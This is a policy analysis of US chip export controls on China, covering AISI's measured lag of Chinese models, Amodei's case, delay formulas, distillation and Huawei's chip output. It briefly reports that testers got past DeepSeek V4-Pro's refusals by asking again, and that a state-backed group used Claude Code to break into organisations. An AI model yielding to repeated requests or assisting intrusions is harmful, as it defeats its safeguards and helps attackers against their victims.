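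The lag shrank while the controls were in force, which is awkward for their defenders. That doesn't prove the controls failed, since Chinese models might have been closer still without them. Smuggled chips and distillation may also explain some of the catching up. AISI gives less weight to the result from its ranges, where the lag was longest, and warns that the figures can't be used to predict whether open models will match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But the example of Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, casts doubt on how well denying chips works. The United States blacklisted Zhipu in January 2025, and according to Bresnick it has since released a model that it trained on Chinese chips.

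A long attack run on one of AISI's cyber ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. The safeguards on the Chinese models barely hindered the testers, who just asked again when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task.

If a lag of four to seven months also held for GPT-6.2 Astra, anyone could download a model with similar skills by about the middle of 2027. AISI regards this interval as time for defenders to prepare, because companies with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. A longer interval helps only those who use it, as with the replacement of weak encryption. Three more months would help a bank that repairs its systems every week, but not a water company that still runs software from 2015.

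The argument also doesn't require AI to keep improving. If progress stopped this month, American models would still have an ability that AISI had not found in any Chinese model it had tested by July, and a delay in matching it would still help. The benefit would be temporary, because Chinese developers would eventually catch up. If American models keep improving, the delay can last, and the size of the benefit then depends on how capable AI becomes.

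Attackers can also avoid training a model themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. The group needed no chips of its own, and only Anthropic could cut off its access. Someone who stole the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra would need a handful of chips to run the model, as the first row of the table shows, and export licensing could not prevent the theft.

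## Why controls gain value as AI grows more powerful and more dependent on computing

Among near-term uses of AI, hacking best supports the case for country-wide controls, because a shortage of chips can delay the training of a model that breaks into networks unaided. People who expect AGI make the same argument with higher stakes. They want the United States to be the first to have a model that could do the work of a country's best scientists, engineers and military planners. Their argument is about *A(s)*, the first section's term for the extra benefit of a control if very powerful AI arrives while the control still matters.

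Their argument has four steps:

1. Very powerful AI would give the country that has it a large military and economic advantage.
2. Building such AI, and running it on a useful scale, takes a great deal of compute.
3. Export controls reduce the compute that a rival can get.
4. Controls therefore delay the rival or limit what it can do, and this is worth more the larger the advantage is and the more compute it takes.

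The benefit of export controls is roughly the length of the delay they cause multiplied by the value of each month of delay. If someone could build superintelligence on a few hundred chips, controls would delay nobody, however much was at stake. If the best AI needed millions of chips but was only useful for writing advertisements, controls would cause a delay, but it would be worth very little.

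Chip controls also need not become obsolete the way the old supercomputer controls did. Simulating a warhead doesn't take more computing each year, but the computing needed for a frontier model can keep rising as long as developers compete by using more of it.

### Amodei's case

The best-known version of this argument is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, which came close to the best American models on some tasks. DeepSeek reported that it had spent about $6 million training V3, the model it built R1 on. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent, and many people concluded that the controls had failed, but Amodei thought they had become more important.

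He started from scaling, the tendency of models to improve as companies spend more on training them. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent, and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Engineers also keep finding cheaper ways to get the same result, and he guessed that the cost of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. But more capable models are worth so much to companies that they spend the savings on training better ones, so cheaper training hadn't reduced their demand for chips.

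On this view, DeepSeek was roughly on trend. Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost one would expect by then. R1 added reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers are right. The method was so new that a little spending still produced large gains, so several companies could briefly build models of similar quality. DeepSeek also reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100 and its weaker variants), worth about $1 billion, so its success was little evidence that a company could do without them.

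Amodei expected AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. He feared that if China had them too, it would put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its large industrial base, take the lead. If China didn't have them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, he thought they might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one. He wrote that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

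His prediction about enforcement has been his least accurate. He thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars of trade but would struggle to hide ten billion. David Feith gave the Senate a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, which comes to about $20 billion at $30,000 a chip.

Amodei repeated the argument at Davos in January 2026, days after BIS eased the rules for the H200. He compared chip sales to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He also rejected the idea that the United States should sell chips to keep China dependent on American suppliers. According to Analytics India Magazine, he said that this might make sense for telecoms equipment, but that a country with powerful AI would have the equivalent of 100 million people smarter than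 any Nobel Prize winner. His reply works only if one accepts that forecast. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

### One laboratory or a whole country

In the CSIS paper on the "AGI laurel", Barath Harithas presents the argument as military and economic planners see it. He writes that they believe the first country to reach AGI will begin a "hundred-year dynasty", whether or not AGI is a good name for it. He agrees with Amodei that compute is important, but cares less about China's total compute than about whether one Chinese laboratory can match the Americans. China's government can move chips to that laboratory from everyone else.

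Harithas thought China could already assemble 100,000 GPUs, as many as the largest American training cluster had when he wrote, and might keep pace until clusters reached 300,000 or 500,000. It could combine smuggled chips, weakened chips that Nvidia had designed for China, and Huawei's own. He expected this mix to fall short around 2030, when one frontier model might require millions of GPUs. He saw the purpose of controls as making frontier AI too difficult to develop with such a mix.

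Such controls do the most good if AGI comes late and takes an enormous amount of compute. By Harithas's own account, they will fail if a laboratory can reach AGI with 300,000 GPUs, and they will do so at the moment he thinks matters most. Someone who expects AGI very soon, on machines not much larger than today's, should therefore have less confidence in chip controls than someone who expects it in 2032 on much larger ones.

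### How long a delay controls can buy

A simple model makes the argument easier to test. Let a developer's progress be

*P = a × ln(C) + ln(A)*

where *C* is compute and *A* is the quality of its algorithms, measured by how much compute they save. If *a* = 1, doubling *A* is worth the same as doubling *C*. A value below 1 means that a developer who loses chips can partly make up for them in other ways.

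Suppose that controls cut a rival's compute by a factor of *r*. Since ln(*C*/*r*) = ln(*C*) − ln(*r*), the rival loses *a* × ln(*r*) of progress. If its progress grows by *γ* a year, it makes up the loss after

*delay = a × ln(r) / γ*

years. With a tenfold cut, *a* = 1 and algorithms that improve sixfold a year, *γ* is ln(6), or 1.79, and the delay is 2.30/1.79, about 1.3 years. With *a* = 0.5 it is 0.64 years. If *a* = 1 and the rival's smaller stock of chips also grows fourfold a year, *γ* rises to 3.18 and the delay is 0.72 years, a little under nine months.

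Making controls very strict brings diminishing returns, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the cut in computing power. A hundredfold cut delays the rival only twice as long as a tenfold one.

Only the growth of *A* appears in the formula, not its level. This supports Amodei's reply about DeepSeek. When everyone adopts a more efficient method, both countries move forward and the lag between them stays the same. But the method also lets a country with few chips reach any given ability sooner. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, which 2,800 H200s could do in a month. Better algorithms therefore do much more to weaken a control meant to keep a particular ability from China, such as automated hacking, than one meant to keep China behind.

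### How fast algorithms improve

The figure of sixfold a year comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models to place them on one scale of ability. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in the same generation share their data and methods and differ mainly in compute, so their scores show how much compute alone contributes. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to algorithms.

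Frontier models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year on this scale, and better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3, a little over half. The central estimate is very uncertain because estimates differed across the three generations, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. The table shows how the rate of algorithmic improvement affects the delay from a tenfold cut, with *a* = 1. The first row uses a rate that Amodei's team estimated in 2020, and the second uses his guess for 2025.

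| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Delay if the rival's compute stays fixed | Delay if it grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold | 4.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 0.83 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 0.72 years |
| 50-fold | 0.59 years | 0.43 years |

The right-hand column is more realistic because China's stock of chips is growing. In that column, a tenfold cut causes a delay of between five and fifteen months, which is a fairly narrow range.

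Progress may have sped up since then. Anthropic allowed METR, an outside evaluator, to examine its research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic's progress is now at least twice as fast as it ever was before AI contributed much to the research. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

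If the rival's progress also doubled in speed, a delay of 0.72 years would shrink to about four months. The gap in ability, *a* × ln(*r*), would stay the same, but the rival would close it sooner. This would hurt a bank that needs time to repair its software, because the repairs would take as many months as before. A general facing an enemy with weaker AI would care more about the gap in ability than the delay. The conclusion that faster AI progress raises the total value of controls therefore requires the further assumption that the value of a month's lead rises faster than *γ*.

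### Frontier models that needed little compute

The best evidence against the second step comes from Amodei's own company, Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. Sam McCandlish, another founder, added that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude needed, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

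A run of that size would take 100,000 H200s about a month. China had roughly two million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so a Chinese laboratory with 5 per cent of them could have trained most of this year's Claude models in about a month each, if it had known how. Export licences cannot stop employees from taking that knowledge with them when they leave a company.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring compute. Another member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan had written "most", and that the strongest models, such as Mythos, may well have used more. If so, chips matter most for the models a rival would most want.

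Kaplan also compared models that had predicted text almost equally well before any reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 was the better predictor of text. An official who expected in 2022 that the country able to train the best text predictor would have the best AI would have missed most of these gains. But reinforcement learning also requires chips, because the model has to produce a great many attempts. The comparison therefore shows that developers now use chips differently, not that they can manage without them.

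### Learning from American models

A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), and found that the practice had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model from Alibaba.

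A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of chips because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it. An American official told the agency that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese companies disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Neither side offered a measurement, and both had an interest in the answer.

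In the model, distillation lowers *a* because it replaces some of the computing that a laboratory would otherwise have to do. Each new American model gives Chinese developers something better to copy, so they may never fall very far behind, but copying can't put them ahead. Distillation is therefore a serious problem for an official who wants China to stay two years behind and a smaller one for an official who only wants the United States to be first. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

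American companies can limit distillation by watching for it or by not releasing their best models. Chip controls don't help with that, but they do affect the use of a distilled model, which still needs chips to run. Reuters notes that a distilled model doesn't acquire all the abilities of the original.

### What the other chips are for

Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. At $3 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $210 million, or 2 per cent of that quarter's spending, and a year of spending at the quarter's rate would rent 1.5 million H200s around the clock. Amodei's "millions of chips" was therefore about right for a leading company in 2026,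 but wrong if he meant a single training run.

Much of the rest goes to experiments and to serving customers. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research in the same article where he disclosed how little his models had needed. Both can be true because researchers find better algorithms by testing many ideas, most of which fail, and each test takes chips. The final training run is cheap partly because the company has already paid for the failed experiments.

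Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts this into a formula, which Ryan Greenblatt proposed. The speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to

*(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45*

By this formula, a tenfold cut in research compute slows progress by a factor of 10^0.45, or about 2.8. In the earlier example, the rival's *γ* then falls from 1.79 to 0.64, and it needs 3.6 years instead of 1.3 to make up what it lost at the start. It also falls further behind every year. The formula is too pessimistic about a real follower, which can read papers, hire people and distil, so it doesn't have to make every discovery itself. But it shows that anyone who treats algorithms as a substitute for chips can't assume that a country without chips will find those algorithms just as fast.

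Tadepalli applied the formula to the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI's contribution to research. Tadepalli thinks a company with more productive researchers would also buy more chips for them, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. The dependence on chips could grow as AI does more of the research, because AI researchers also run on chips. If AI agents did all of the research, a tenfold cut in chips would reduce both terms in the formula and slow progress tenfold.

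Some better algorithms also yield large gains only on large machines. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves a tenth of the compute in a small training run but makes a very large run four times as efficient. A laboratory with only small machines might test such a design and wrongly reject it.

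Chinese developers have complained of the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on high-end chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research. These complaints are useful evidence, but developers also have an interest in making them, because a chip shortage can excuse a weaker model and support requests to Beijing for subsidies or to Washington for licences.

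### Running the models

Once a country has trained an AI model, how much it can use the model depends on how much computing it has for inference. If each of Amodei's 100 million geniuses needs as much computing as one of the army's software agents in the previous section, one H200 can run ten of them, and running all 100 million would take ten million H200s. China's two million H200s could run 20 million geniuses.

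The number of agents a country can run falls in proportion to its chips, not logarithmically. A tenfold cut in chips delays a training run by months, but it removes nine in ten agents for as long as the cut lasts. Concentrating chips in one laboratory doesn't help, because the number of agents depends on the national total, which Harithas considered secondary. Better algorithms would let each chip run more agents, but they would do the same for American chips.

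Whether 20 million geniuses are much worse than 100 million depends on the work. Finding one flaw in an encryption standard may take a few dozen, as the attack on HAWK suggests. Running a war economy, or designing and testing thousands of products at once, could occupy as many as a country can supply. Growing dependence on compute therefore adds most to the value of controls if countries come to want AI labour in very large amounts. That is a forecast about demand as much as about intelligence, and one can hold it without expecting superintelligence.

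### The present gap

Harithas projected from industry data that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. He also found that American companies' chips had thirty times the 300 exaflops that Beijing planned for a national computing network. That comparison is misleading because it uses Nvidia's fastest 8-bit rating, while Chinese planners normally count 32-bit operations.

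The threefold ratio in accelerators is also flawed, because it counts slow chips the same as fast ones. The Chinese total consists of 790,000 older Nvidia chips, 1.9 million H20s and similar models, and 1.9 million Huawei chips. An H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's TPP, so 1.9 million of them match only about 285,000 H100s. But Harithas also left out smuggled chips, which by Feith's median estimate had more than twice as much computing power as the H20s. If the average American accelerator is about as fast as an H100, the American total of 14.3 million is about seven times Feith's two million for China.

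With the faster value of *γ*, 3.18, a three- to sevenfold gap corresponds to a lag of about four to seven months. AISI found the same lag between Chinese open models and American closed ones on hacking tests. The agreement is partly luck, since the formula leaves out distillation and researchers' skill, but it suggests the model isn't absurd.

Controls cause only part of the gap, though. American companies would have bought more chips than Chinese ones anyway, because they have more money to spend on them. The factor *r* is the compute China would have had under free sale divided by the compute it has. If China would have had half the American total but actually has a fifth, *r* is 2.5, and the controls account for a delay of three and a half months.

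The same method gives a rough estimate of how much time China could gain from the recent approvals. If the nearly 900,000 chips that the United States has approved for China were all H200s and all arrived, they would raise the end-of-2025 stock from about 2.0 to 2.9 million H100 equivalents. If the chips were spread across the country, China would gain about six weeks. If they all went to one laboratory that had 100,000 chips, its compute would grow tenfold and it would gain nearly nine months. How long *r* stays large depends on when China's own factories can make up the difference.

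### What a lead of some months could be worth

Because all these delays are short, the argument depends heavily on its first step, about advantages. In Amodei's account, a lead of months can become lasting through AI that improves AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It adds that, given enough compute, the trend points towards a system that designs its own successor, though no such system exists yet.

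In the model, this could help the leader. Suppose a rival is a factor of ten behind in compute, a lag of 0.72 years, when the leader's AI becomes good enough to double the speed of the leader's research. If the leader keeps its discoveries secret, the rival reaches that level 0.72 years later. By then the leader has gone twice as far as it otherwise would have, and the rival is behind by the equivalent of a factor of a hundred in compute. The lag is still 0.72 years, but the gap in ability has doubled on the logarithmic scale. If the discoveries leak, the rival speeds up at once and the gap stays at a factor of ten. Laboratory security therefore matters at least as much as chips to anyone relying on a self-reinforcing lead.

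Even a large lead in AI matters only if the leader can use it before it closes. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination, and why energy, factories, minerals and alliances should count for so little. With AI at its present level, this is a strong objection. A country eight months ahead can steal secrets and repair its own software first, but it can't build a fleet in that time, even with the help of its models. The objection is weaker if we assume more capable AI, since a superintelligence might find a way to disable an enemy's weapons without building anything. Belief in very powerful AI therefore affects the argument in two ways, by raising the probability *p* and by shortening the estimated time a leader would need to do something decisive.

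Bauschard also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI strong enough to make everything else irrelevant. Amodei (2026) has become more worried about this himself. He wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that developers must slow down so that safety work can catch up. A lead over China would make this easier, because a company eight months ahead could spend six of those months on safety and still be first. For people who fear losing control of AI, that may be the best use of chip controls. But the lead helps with safety only if American companies agree to use it that way, and the controls don't stop Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from racing one another.

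## Whether powerful AI arrives before China can make its own chips

Chip controls can delay Chinese developers only while China lacks good chips of its own, and the controls may shorten that time. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, giving it more revenue and more customers to learn from. The value of the controls may therefore depend on whether very powerful AI arrives before China can make good chips in large numbers.

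*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a summary from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, compares two possible dates for the arrival of transformative AI. If it arrives within two or three years, the controls could keep China from using it on a large scale. If it takes a decade or more, China will probably be making its own advanced chips by then. In that case, American companies will have lost revenue for nothing, and the controls will have made China independent sooner. The think tank names Dario Amodei as someone who expects the earlier date, and Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, as someone who doubts that controls can work for a decade.

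It also warns that China would lose less from a war over Taiwan if it made its own chips, while the United States would lose as much as before. Even before China catches up, it has less to lose because American rules stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. But both countries would also lose the huge numbers of simpler chips that Taiwan makes for cars and machinery.

The timing argument comes down to a condition. A new control can affect who has powerful AI first only if

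*time until the control acts < time until powerful AI < time until Chinese chips suffice*

Nobody knows the middle term, but there is evidence about the other two.

### How soon a control has any effect

In an online debate in 2025, an AI policy researcher argued that decisions about where to make chips would matter little whether or not powerful AI came soon. If it came before about 2028, new factories would open too late. If AI merely added a few per cent a year to economic growth, chips would go wherever they earned the most, much as Russian oil is still sold despite sanctions. The countries whose businesses made the best use of AI would gain the most, whoever owned the chips.

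People who work on chip policy replied that controls take effect at very different speeds. A company needs six to twelve months to buy and install chips, and another six to eighteen to build a model with them. A control on chips therefore starts to affect Chinese models after one to two years, or sooner if the chips would have been used only to run existing models. Controls on chipmaking machines are slower. ASML has been unable to sell its most advanced machines to China since 2019, and by about 2023 this was clearly holding back SMIC. At that pace, a new control on machines would take about five years to affect AI. Controls on memory and chip design software fall in between.

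Those who replied also rejected the choice between short and long timelines. One thought controls would matter a great deal if powerful AI came any time before 2035, because China was unlikely to catch up in chipmaking before then. Leaks didn't make controls worthless either, since the sanctions on Russian oil also leaked but still forced Russia to sell at $15 to $20 a barrel below the world price.

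The researcher who had started the debate then accepted that controls on chip exports probably matter, but not that policy on chip production does. There was still a good objection to controls on chipmaking machines, because many of the people most worried about AI expect the decisive events by 2029 or 2030. A control that begins to affect AI in 2030 is too late by their own forecasts.

The researcher also suggested that cheap Chinese electricity could make up for inefficient chips, but at present chip prices even free electricity would offset only a small difference in chip quality. An H200 with its share of the server and cooling uses about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs about $1,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip is bought for $35,000 and lasts five years, it costs $7,000 a year.

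A control on renting chips can have an effect within months, because it takes away computing power that Chinese companies are already using. But the American government issued its rule on foreign data centres in November 2026, four years after the first chip rule. Estimates of how soon a control will have an effect are too short if they leave out the time officials take to write it.

### What Chinese factories produce

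Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its output has the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The newest Huawei chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places one version of the chip between the H100 and the H200. The higher ranking probably comes from the Ascend's faster 4-bit arithmetic, which those Nvidia chips don't support.

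China can't yet make all of these chips by itself, mainly because it makes too little fast memory. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign fast memory in late 2024, before American restrictions took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that only 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips use fast memory made in China, while half use a slower kind and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. If Huawei used only Chinese fast memory, it would make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year.

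SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a more optimistic forecast for the processors themselves. It projects that SMIC will be able to process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if all the wafers went to Huawei. Both estimates can be right, because a processor is of little use for AI without suitable memory.

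China's progress therefore depends heavily on CXMT, its largest memory maker. In the summer, AsiaOne published a report that the Commerce Department had put off blacklisting CXMT, DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid friction with Beijing. Officials who mainly wanted to keep China from making its own AI chips probably would not have put off blacklisting CXMT.

Analysts have underestimated Huawei before. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), deliberately made an extreme assumption, that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make that many. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei planned to make at most 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, in 2026. The main Ascend chips contain two dies each,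 so Epoch AI's estimate is almost twice that plan. But Nvidia has grown very quickly too. Even on CFR's extreme assumptions, Huawei would go from producing 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027.

The gap is smaller for running models, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic. Huawei's output in 2028, measured by memory speed, would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's. If the best version of the Ascend 950 costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. A Chinese company that uses Huawei chips to serve customers may therefore pay little more per answer, if it can get enough chips.

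Epoch AI's optimistic scenario has Huawei making the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but the same estimates have Nvidia's output roughly doubling each year between 2026 and 2028. If it kept doubling, Nvidia would make the equivalent of about 400 million H100s in 2030, and Huawei would make about 4 per cent as many.

Suppose Huawei makes 15 million in 2030 and doubles its output every year after that. It would catch up with Nvidia around 2033 if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, or around 2035 if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2030. When China catches up therefore depends as much on when American growth slows, perhaps for lack of electricity or money, as on Chinese production.

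Huawei also hopes to get round its lack of advanced printing machines by stacking one layer of circuits on another. It plans to release its first AI chip of this kind in 2030. It can still import most of the machines that bond the layers, because American rules don't cover them. Nvidia is expected to stack much denser circuits in 2028.

### Training on Chinese chips

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but according to Epoch AI it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Much of the trouble comes from Huawei's software, which is far less mature than CUDA, the software programmers use to run their work on Nvidia's chips.

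Other companies have trained models on Chinese chips. Bresnick reported that Zhipu, the blacklisted developer of the GLM-5 series, has released one. *Huawei AI Chips*, by the consultancy ChoZan, lists iFlytek, SenseTime and China Mobile as training on Ascend, and says that DeepSeek runs its R1 and V4 models on it. But Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. That conflicts with the report about Zhipu, unless the company used Chinese chips for one model and Nvidia's for another.

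A complete ban on American chips would therefore no longer stop China from training large models, but Chinese laboratories would train them more slowly, need more engineers, and have less room for failed experiments. They still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them, which is good evidence that Chinese chips are not yet an equal substitute.

### Three dates for powerful AI

If very powerful AI arrives by the end of 2028, a new chip control will affect Chinese models shortly before then, if at all, and a new control on chipmaking machines will take effect far too late. The older controls still matter because they helped determine how many chips China has now. Someone who expects powerful AI this soon has little reason to work on new rules for machines but a strong reason to oppose large chip sales, since chips sold today could be running within a year.

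Controls are most valuable if powerful AI arrives between about 2029 and 2035. By then, the existing controls on machines will have had years to hold back Chinese factories, and the stockpile of foreign memory will be gone. New controls on machines could also take effect in time. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's best chip does about seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's today and will do about 17.5 times as much next year. The think tank considers only arrival in two or three years or in a decade or more, which leaves out most of this period.

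If powerful AI takes much longer, China may have caught up in chipmaking by then, and the controls may have helped it do so. A ban on selling chips to China gives Huawei customers, but a ban on selling chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. The worst long-run policy would be to withhold finished chips while freely selling the machines that make them.

The International Center for Law & Economics notes that American toolmakers did very good business in their first two years under the controls, though they had warned of a "death spiral" when the controls began. ASML made 29 per cent of its sales in China in 2023. Much of the equipment sold there was for simpler chips, but some of it also helps make advanced ones, so the machine controls did less to slow China in those years than they might have.

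American chip designers could lose the Chinese market for good. This is a cost of the controls only if China would otherwise have kept buying from them.

### Would more sales keep China dependent?

In April 2026, Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". His argument and the commerce secretary's case for keeping Chinese developers on American technology both rest on the idea that a chipmaker benefits when developers use its chips. Engineers who have written programs for Nvidia's CUDA software can't easily move them to another company's chips. Demanding customers also find faults that the chipmaker can fix, so its software improves with each new AI model they build. Epoch AI thinks export controls may be giving Huawei this advantage by pushing Chinese laboratories' work onto its chips, though it thinks this is at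 an early stage.

So the mechanism is real, but it works only if China allows its companies to buy. The easing of the H200 rules in January 2026 tested this. By July the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called the quantity shipped "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

Deliveries then rose somewhat. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first shipments under Chinese import permits in August. Washington had allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). About 600,000 more were still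 in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports.

The latest figure comes from Nvidia, which sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and has since stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $30,000 a chip, that would pay for about 80,000 chips. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts unless it hasn't yet counted most of them as sales. Nvidia's figure is safer to rely on, because the Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people.

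By the delay formula in the previous section, 80,000 chips spread across China would speed up its developers by four or five days. If Beijing released all 600,000, the gain would be about a month.

Chinese companies wanted more H200s. By the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing still kept most of the chips out. It reportedly offered companies limited numbers for training and wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference, where Huawei is most competitive. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American chips, Technopolis News reported.

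Supporters of controls reply to Huang that China wanted self-sufficiency long before October 2022. The government set up a large national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its 2015 Made in China 2025 plan came with a goal of meeting 70 per cent of the country's chip demand at home by 2025. Huawei released the first version of its AI software in 2018. SMEE, a Shanghai company founded in 2002, was supposed to give China its own machines for printing circuits, but it still had almost no market share in 2025.

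This reply is right about the government's aims but not about the companies. American restrictions on ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 had already shown Beijing that it might be cut off from its suppliers. But before 2022, Alibaba and ByteDance could buy Nvidia's best chips and had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. The controls probably sped up the move to Chinese chips, mainly by changing what private companies were willing to buy. The H200 episode can't show by how much, because it took place after three years of controls. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had also taken offence at American talk of keeping Chinese developers hooked, and told companies to avoid the H20.

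The episode does show that the United States can't now keep China dependent just by offering to sell it chips. American chips may still slightly slow China's move to its own. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with American rules. If each card stays just under the 4,800 TPP limit, it has at most 30 per cent of an H100's computing power, and the whole order could match about 900,000 H100s, slightly more than everything Huawei will make this year. The cards suit inference much better than training. A supporter of Huang would count the order as 3 million chips that Huawei didn't sell, while an opponent would count it as a large addition to China's compute.

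If Beijing keeps refusing to import the H200 in large numbers, banning the chip loses the United States little revenue and does little to delay China. The ban on Blackwell chips, however, still seems to make them scarce in China, since sellers offered Chinese buyers servers with those chips for more than 20 million yuan in October. Nvidia says it doesn't need Chinese orders for its overall revenue, because other customers are waiting for its newer chips. Losing the Chinese market will hurt Nvidia more once it can no longer sell everything it makes.

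### Near-term uses with the same timing problem

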